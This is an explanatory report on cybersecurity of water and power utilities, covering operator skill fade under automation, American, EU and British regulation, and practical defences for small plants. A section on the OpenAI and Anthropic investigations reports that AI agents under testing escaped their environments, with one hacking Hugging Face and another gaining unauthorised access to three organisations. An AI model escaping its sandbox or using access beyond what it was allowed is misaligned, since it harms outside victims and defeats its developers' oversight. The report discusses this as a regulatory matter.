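Requiring human approval helps only if the human is in a position to disagree. Suppose a model checks 1,000 pumps every day, one of them is about to fail, and the model raises a false alarm for 1 percent of the healthy ones. The operator gets about ten false alarms for each real one. After a month, many operators would stop checking the alarms closely. They may also stop checking if the model is very accurate, because it has always been right.

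The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this trap in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave operators the rest, usually the rare and difficult cases. The operators' main job becomes watching a system that hardly ever fails, and people are bad at paying attention when nothing happens. Operators also get less practice at running the plant. When the automation fails, they have to take over in unusual conditions, with rusty skills and a poor sense of what the plant has been doing.

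Bainbridge also noticed that the problem is hard to see in the first operators of an automated plant, because they learned the work by hand and can still step in. The next generation never had that practice. Operators get less practice as the automation improves, so the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training. Owners who automated to save on staff are unlikely to want to spend that money.

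AI could make the problem worse. An engineer can read an ordinary PLC program and see that a pump starts when the level reaches two metres. If a model weighs hundreds of readings to control the pump, the operator may not be able to tell why it started, and so learns less by watching it. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff may lose the manual skills they need during a failure. They recommend training people to check an AI's output against independent evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or the sound of a machine. The advice is sensible, but the agencies give no measurements of how quickly skills fade.

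Recent attacks are a rough test of whether staff can still cope, and the results are fairly encouraging. Crews in Ukraine, Aliquippa, Braham and several other places maintained or restored service by hand. But most of these outages were short, and utilities that coped badly have less reason to talk about it. These plants also had conventional automation, so their experience doesn't show how staff would cope after ten years of relying on AI.

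The more immediate shortage seems to be of people. If a utility has 60 pumping stations and each needs a half-hour visit, including travel, every eight hours, the visits take 30 hours of work per shift. That requires four people on duty day and night, or about 17 full-time employees before allowing for illness or holidays. A utility with ten operators could manage for a few days on overtime, but not for a month, however skilled they are.

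AI could therefore weaken manual operation if utilities use it to replace staff who retire and the remaining staff get less practice. Neither loss would be visible while the AI worked. A utility could test for both by switching the AI off for a few days each year, without telling the operators the date in advance. It would be wise to start while the people who ran the plant without AI still work there and can teach the others.

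## Rules and defences in the United States, the European Union and Britain

A large American power company can be fined under federal rules for letting people log in to important grid controls without proper checks, but a water utility that leaves a pump controller on the public internet usually breaks no federal rule. The European Union regulates device makers as well as operators, and Britain is partway through updating its law. Even strict rules help only if plants can follow them, and many American water plants have only a handful of staff.

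### Binding standards for the grid

The American rules for power companies originated with a blackout in 2003. Wiseman and Sullivan write in *Mandatory Reliability Standards and FERC Enforcement Procedures* that a few power lines in Ohio touched overgrown trees and tripped. Over the next 13 minutes, cascading failures cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A joint government task force recommended mandatory standards with substantial penalties, and Congress provided for them in a 2005 law. An industry body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), writes the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them.

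The cybersecurity standards apply to companies that own or run the high-voltage grid and the larger power stations. Auditors visit routinely, and penalties can reach $1 million per violation per day, according to Reliamag's *NERC CIP Compliance Guide for Electric Utilities*. Actual penalties can be far smaller. The trade publication RTO Insider reports that FERC approved a $40,000 penalty against several Duke Energy facilities for breaking reliability standards.

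The standards are lighter for computer systems whose misuse would do less harm to the grid. In March 2026, FERC (2026) approved stricter rules for these low-impact systems, including checks on who is logging in remotely. It cited the risk of a coordinated attack through many small sites, roughly what had happened in Poland three months earlier. The standards still do not cover local distribution networks.

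### What the law asks of water utilities

The Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026) describes the much looser rules for water. A community water system that serves more than 3,300 people must assess its risks, including risks to its computers, and write an emergency plan. It must certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that it has done both, and review the work every five years. No federal standard specifies how secure the controllers have to be.

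About 81 percent of the country's 49,500 community systems are below the threshold, so even the assessment is voluntary for them. The threshold makes some sense for public health, because those systems serve only 7 percent of customers, but less sense against attackers who hit small towns as readily as cities, as the July 2026 attackers did.

Many larger systems don't comply either. In 2024, EPA said that more than 70 percent of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic requirements of this law. The overall rate may be lower if inspectors chose systems they already suspected. EPA's inspector general separately examined 1,062 systems that each served at least 50,000 people, and found critical or high-risk weaknesses at 97 of them, which together serve about 26.6 million people.

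### The requirement that EPA withdrew

EPA tried to close part of this gap in March 2023 without a new law. State inspectors already visit public water systems, typically every three years, for a sanitary survey. EPA said in a memorandum that existing regulations required states to evaluate the cybersecurity of OT during these visits or through an equivalent process.

Arkansas, Missouri and Iowa challenged the memorandum in a federal appeals court on 17 April, according to the law firm Mitchell Williams. Two industry groups, the American Water Works Association (AWWA) and the National Rural Water Association, also went to court. The challengers argued that EPA had skipped the procedure for making new rules and had expanded the surveys beyond what the law allowed. The court suspended the memorandum on 12 July. *Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum of March 3, 2023* (Fox, 2023) informed state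 officials on 11 October that EPA was withdrawing it because of the litigation. The court therefore never decided whether the memorandum was lawful.

AWWA (2023) also objected on practical grounds that sanitary surveys "are not the right tool for the job". A state inspector who understands filters and pumps may know little about networks, so the objection is fair for a full security audit. It is weaker for a check of whether a controller has a public address and still uses its default password. An inspector could learn to do that check in an afternoon, and it would have caught many of the weaknesses that attackers used in July 2026.

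AWWA supports a different bill, under which an independent organisation would write minimum standards for water utilities and EPA would oversee it, much as happens with electricity. The Congressional Research Service points out that water systems, unlike power companies, mostly aren't connected to one another, so an attack on one town's system doesn't spread to others. That weakens the case for copying the grid's rules only slightly, because towns with separate water systems may still use the same contractor and the same model of controller.

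### Washington since the 2026 attacks

Congress has mostly discussed funding. On 23 July, days before the Minnesota attacks, WaterISAC's *Senate Committee Advances WRDA 2026 with New Cybersecurity Provisions for Water Systems* (2026) reported that a Senate committee had unanimously approved a water bill with funding for cybersecurity. One programme in the bill would provide $25 million a year for resilience, including measures against cyberattacks.

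The Water Cyber Shield Act, which two Democratic senators introduced in August, would go further. According to Senator Schiff's office's *Summary of Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026* (2026), EPA would set baseline standards that vary with a system's size and risk, inspect a representative sample of systems each year, and order corrections. The bill would authorise $300 million each for drinking water and wastewater systems, though smaller wastewater plants would be exempt. The standards and inspections would be the main change, since larger drinking water systems are already required to consider risks to their computers.

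Its prospects are uncertain. *'Frightening' cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations* (Willson, 2026) reports that Republicans and the industry have long fought such mandates. Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican who chairs the relevant Senate committee, called the attacks "frightening" but argued that utilities needed more resources.

Mandatory reporting is also late. A 2022 law required CISA to make infrastructure companies report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule, which was still under White House review in November 2026. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA. Senator Schiff's office says the law exempts publicly owned utilities, which make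 up most of the water sector, and his bill would include them.

The White House's Project Watershed 250 is a voluntary six-month pilot in which 13 companies, including Microsoft, Google and Dragos, provide free services to water utilities in Texas (Axios, *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems*, 2026). eSecurity Planet's *Project Watershed 250* questions whether the utilities can keep the protection once the donated help ends.

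The Water Watch Center, a private programme, pays security firms to advise rural utilities and monitor their networks. The National Rural Water Association, which had fought the 2023 requirement in court, runs it with a group of volunteer hackers. By November it was helping utilities in 26 states, according to Geller (2026) in *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*. Few systems in those states have sought its help. Teale (2026), in *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help*, reports that more than 100 had contacted the centre since August, about a quarter of one percent of the country's 40,000 small community systems.

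### What a small utility can afford

Rural utilities usually have no security experts on staff. They often lack the capital and planning capacity to upgrade old control equipment, according to the Water Sector Cybersecurity Task Force's *Securing the Future of Water* (2025). Federal help is also shrinking overall. Mihaly (2026), in *The $43 Billion Water Boost Is Over. Now What?*, describes the end of a temporary increase in water funding, which leaves utilities with less money to cover both security and leaking pipes.

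The difficulty is largely one of scale. Suppose a security specialist costs $120,000 a year. That is about $171 per household in a town of 1,700 people and about 700 households, compared with $1.20 in a city of 100,000 households. A shared monitoring service at $6,000 a year would cost each household in the small town about $9. That is affordable, but it would help only if somebody offers such a service and somebody at the utility can act on its warnings.

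The proposed $300 million for drinking water would come to about $6,000 per community system if the EPA divided it evenly. That might pay for a secure gateway and its installation, but not for a new employee.

Travelling specialists would probably make better use of the money. The Department of Agriculture already funds "circuit riders", who drive between rural utilities and help with technical problems, and Tisdale (2026), in testimony to a House subcommittee, recommended a version for cybersecurity. If each rider can deal with two utilities a week, 400 riders could visit all 40,000 small systems in about a year. At $150,000 per rider, including travel, this would cost $60 million. In a pilot, the Cyber Readiness Institute, a nonprofit, gave utilities security training with a coach, and Microsoft's *New findings show how hands-on support can improve water sector cybersecurity* (2026) concludes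 from it that hands-on support helps.

### Whether binding standards reduce incidents

There is little direct evidence on whether these rules prevent attacks. RTO Insider reports that FERC's latest cybersecurity audits produced only four recommendations, the fewest since the programme began in 2016. This suggests that power companies have become better at meeting the standards, or at least at passing audits, but the audits do not count attacks.

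Comparing the power and water sectors also wouldn't show whether the standards improve security. Power companies under the standards are larger and richer than most water utilities, so they would probably have better security even without any rules. Attackers also choose their targets, and nobody has a complete list of incidents in either sector. A better test would compare utilities just above and just below the size at which a rule applies, before and after it takes effect. Mandatory incident reports would make that possible.

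The indirect case for basic standards is fairly strong, because simple precautions would have stopped the July attackers. It is less clear that a rule would get utilities to take them. EPA's 70 percent figure suggests that requiring utilities to certify their own paperwork achieves little, and that inspections and practical help matter more than the wording of the standard.

### Three European laws

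EU law covers operators, manufacturers and AI developers separately.

| Law | Who has duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 directive | operators in 18 sectors, including energy, water and transport | countries had to pass national laws by October 2024 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | makers of devices and software | reporting since 11 September 2026, the rest from 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act, safety components in infrastructure | developers and users of the AI | from 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026 |
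| AI Act, general-purpose models | model developers | since August 2025, with Commission enforcement since August 2026 |

NIS2 is the closest equivalent to the American grid standards, but it also covers water. Operators must manage their cyber risks, which includes keeping backups, checking their suppliers' security and using stronger logins where appropriate. They must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. Senior managers must approve the measures and can be liable for failures. The most important operators face fines of up to €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

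NIS2 generally leaves out organisations with fewer than 50 staff and modest turnover, unless a government decides that their failure would seriously affect the public. Many village waterworks are therefore exempt, as they are in the United States. The Polish attack of December 2025 did little to test the directive, because Poland had not yet put it into national law.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers equipment that is insecure when it arrives, which an operator can't fix. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of its products, including older ones, it must now notify the authorities within 24 hours. From December 2027, new products must have secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws when they go on sale. Manufacturers must also provide security updates for as long as they expect the product to be in use, normally at least five years.

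That should reduce the number of controllers with no password, but slowly, because older ones will stay in use for decades. Manufacturers may also stop supporting hardware long before it wears out. The reports also create a store of information about flaws that may have no patch yet. The Congressional Research Service raises a similar worry about American proposals to collect utilities' vulnerability assessments in one place.

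The EU's AI Act classes an AI system as "high-risk" if its developer intends it as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The developer must test the system, manage its risks, keep logs and design it so that people can oversee it. The act's introductory text lists systems that monitor water pressure as an example of a safety component, and excludes AI used solely for cybersecurity.

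The definition of a safety component depends on what the AI is for, so an AI that schedules pumps to save electricity may not qualify, even though a mistake could leave a town without water. Separate guidance from CISA and its partners would cover that case, but following it is voluntary.

### The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first big test of its powers over AI developers came after AI agents attacked outside organisations during testing in the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The companies volunteered documents, but the Commission's AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) was the original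 report, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays its main findings.

The European Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic in early December and could open investigations that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's yearly sales.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the act applies. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. If the agents used unreleased models, the companies can argue that this exemption covers the incidents. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's servers are real-world systems. But the act describes real-world testing as something a developer deliberately sets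 up to gather data, and an escape doesn't fit that description well.

The companies' reading may be legally sound, but it would produce a bad result. A model is likely to be least predictable before its developer has finished testing it, and a hack does its victim the same harm whether or not the model has been released. If the Commission loses this argument, lawmakers would have good reason to narrow the exemption to tests that stay inside the laboratory. If the models were already on sale in some form, the exemption may not matter.

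### Britain's bill and the proposed compact

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would update Britain's 2018 rules for operators of essential services. It would extend them to companies that manage other organisations' computers, to larger data centres, and to firms that can remotely control 300 megawatts or more of electrical demand. The last group includes aggregators through which an attacker might switch many household devices on or off at once. Regulators could also apply the rules to individual suppliers whose failure would disrupt essential services.

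The bill was still in Parliament in the autumn of 2026, and the government kept adding to it. *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026) describes a possible ban on buying from risky vendors. On 19 October, the government tabled an amendment meant to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Later regulations will set the details, so it is too early to tell what companies will have to report.

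On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office announced a broader proposal. Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" under which humans always keep control of AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law.

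The bill would be legally binding and deals with operators' control of their plants. The compact is about human control of AI, and it does not yet have an agreed text or means of enforcement.

### Engineering defences

Most of the useful defences are old and need no new law.

| Defence | What it stops | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| removing devices from the public internet | strangers who scan for controllers and log in | intruders already in the office or a private network |
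| one-way gateway | commands and logins from outside the plant | infected laptops, memory sticks and updates |
| mechanical limit | overdoses, excess pressure, machines running too fast | a pump that someone has switched off |
| spare controller | a long outage after a lockout or wiper | the same attack on the replacement |
| practised manual operation | an outage that lasts as long as the repairs | exhaustion, if repairs take weeks |

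Taking a device off the internet can be as simple as unplugging its modem. An owner who needs remote access can put the device behind a gateway that checks a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. The gateway needs patching too, as did some of the gateways at the Polish wind and solar farms.

A one-way gateway is a stricter barrier. It typically has a light source on the plant side and a light sensor on the office side, with no equipment for sending anything back. Many industrial protocols require a request before each reply, so a computer inside the plant requests readings from the controllers and sends copies across. A second computer outside stores the copies and responds to requests from the office. An attacker who takes over the office network can falsify those copies but can't send a command to a pump, however sophisticated the software. The owner can't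 control the plant remotely over the same link either.

Mechanical limits work even if an attacker controls every computer. A relief valve opens when the pressure in a pipe pushes back its spring, and a slow gearbox keeps a motor from closing a large valve fast enough to burst the pipe. Engineers can also wire two machines together so that one runs only when the other does. These limits are good at preventing too much of something, such as pressure, but they do nothing when there is too little, which was the usual problem in July 2026.

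A spare controller is useful only with a current copy of its program, which the owner should keep offline. If the owner connects the spare to the same exposed modem, the attacker can lock it within minutes. Staff at the smaller Polish heating plant recovered quickly because they had backups.

Manual operation depends on equipment as well as people. Many pump panels have a switch marked "hand, off, auto". In the "hand" position, electricity reaches the motor without going through the PLC. A plant without this switch may have no safe way to run the pump while the PLC is locked. In recent years, hackers have forced dozens of American water utilities to work manually, take systems offline or suspend customer services, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Cyber Threats Put Water Systems at Risk* (2026).

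### The same defences at a small water plant

A plant like Braham's serves 1,700 customers with two operators, one well and a tower that holds 200,000 litres. At 400 litres per person, the town uses 680,000 litres a day.

Removing the controller from the internet comes first because it is cheap and would have stopped the July lockouts. Without remote access, though, somebody has to visit the plant every day, including weekends. A secure gateway avoids most of those visits, if the town can pay someone to maintain it.

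A one-way gateway is probably a poor choice here. It would let the operators watch the tank from home but not start the pump, and with two staff, remote starting is much of the reason for having a connection. One-way gateways suit large plants with someone on duty all night.

Mechanical limits can make a chlorine overdose nearly harmless. Suppose a town's normal dose is 1 milligram per litre. The plant installs a dosing pump that can deliver at most four times the normal rate, and feeds it from a tank that holds a day and a half's supply. An attacker who turns the pump up fully raises the dose to 4 milligrams per litre, which is the American limit for chlorine in drinking water as a yearly average, and empties the tank in nine hours. The dosing pump also has to stop whenever the well pump does, because chlorine could otherwise build up in still water. A direct wire between the two pumps can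 ensure that it stops.

Running the well by hand is harder to sustain. If the pump delivers 60 cubic metres an hour, it must run for about 11 hours a day, or 79 hours a week, which would fill two people's working weeks if someone had to stay with it. A simple pressure switch would spare them most of that work. The water pressure at the foot of the tower depends on how full the tower is, so the switch can start and stop the pump without a PLC or a network. The operators would still need to inspect the plant, but they could sleep while the pump ran.

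Whether or not the next attacker uses AI, a sensible order for this town would be to take the controller off the internet, change its password, save its program, fit the pressure switch and practise using it. A spare controller can follow when there is money.

### AI for the defenders

Defenders are also starting to use AI. In Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026), officials say AI is helping them find weaknesses in the grid and model how critical systems depend on one another. Such modelling could be valuable because no single company knows which of its customers' backup generators rely on the same fuel depot. The officials' claim is plausible, but they report no measured reduction in risk. Tisdale also recommends that Congress fund AI tools for small water utilities.

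Most measured results on AI defence so far come from laboratories. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, for example, got mixed results from AI defenders on simulated networks. Few utilities would let an AI change settings as freely as those defenders could. Having the AI give advice that a person must approve is safer, but there is a shortage of people who can judge that advice.

Some of the most useful checks don't need AI. An ordinary program can compare a controller's settings with a saved copy every hour and report any difference, which would catch a disabled alarm or an altered limit with very few false positives. AI seems more useful for work that differs between plants, such as explaining a strange log entry to an operator or turning an old wiring diagram into a list of devices to check.

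The Texas pilot could provide the first good figures from working utilities. Its organisers could count exposed controllers before and after, time staff responses in a surprise drill, and randomly assign utilities to receive either AI tools or only ordinary help. They would also need to check again a year after the companies leave, when the towns are paying for their own protection.
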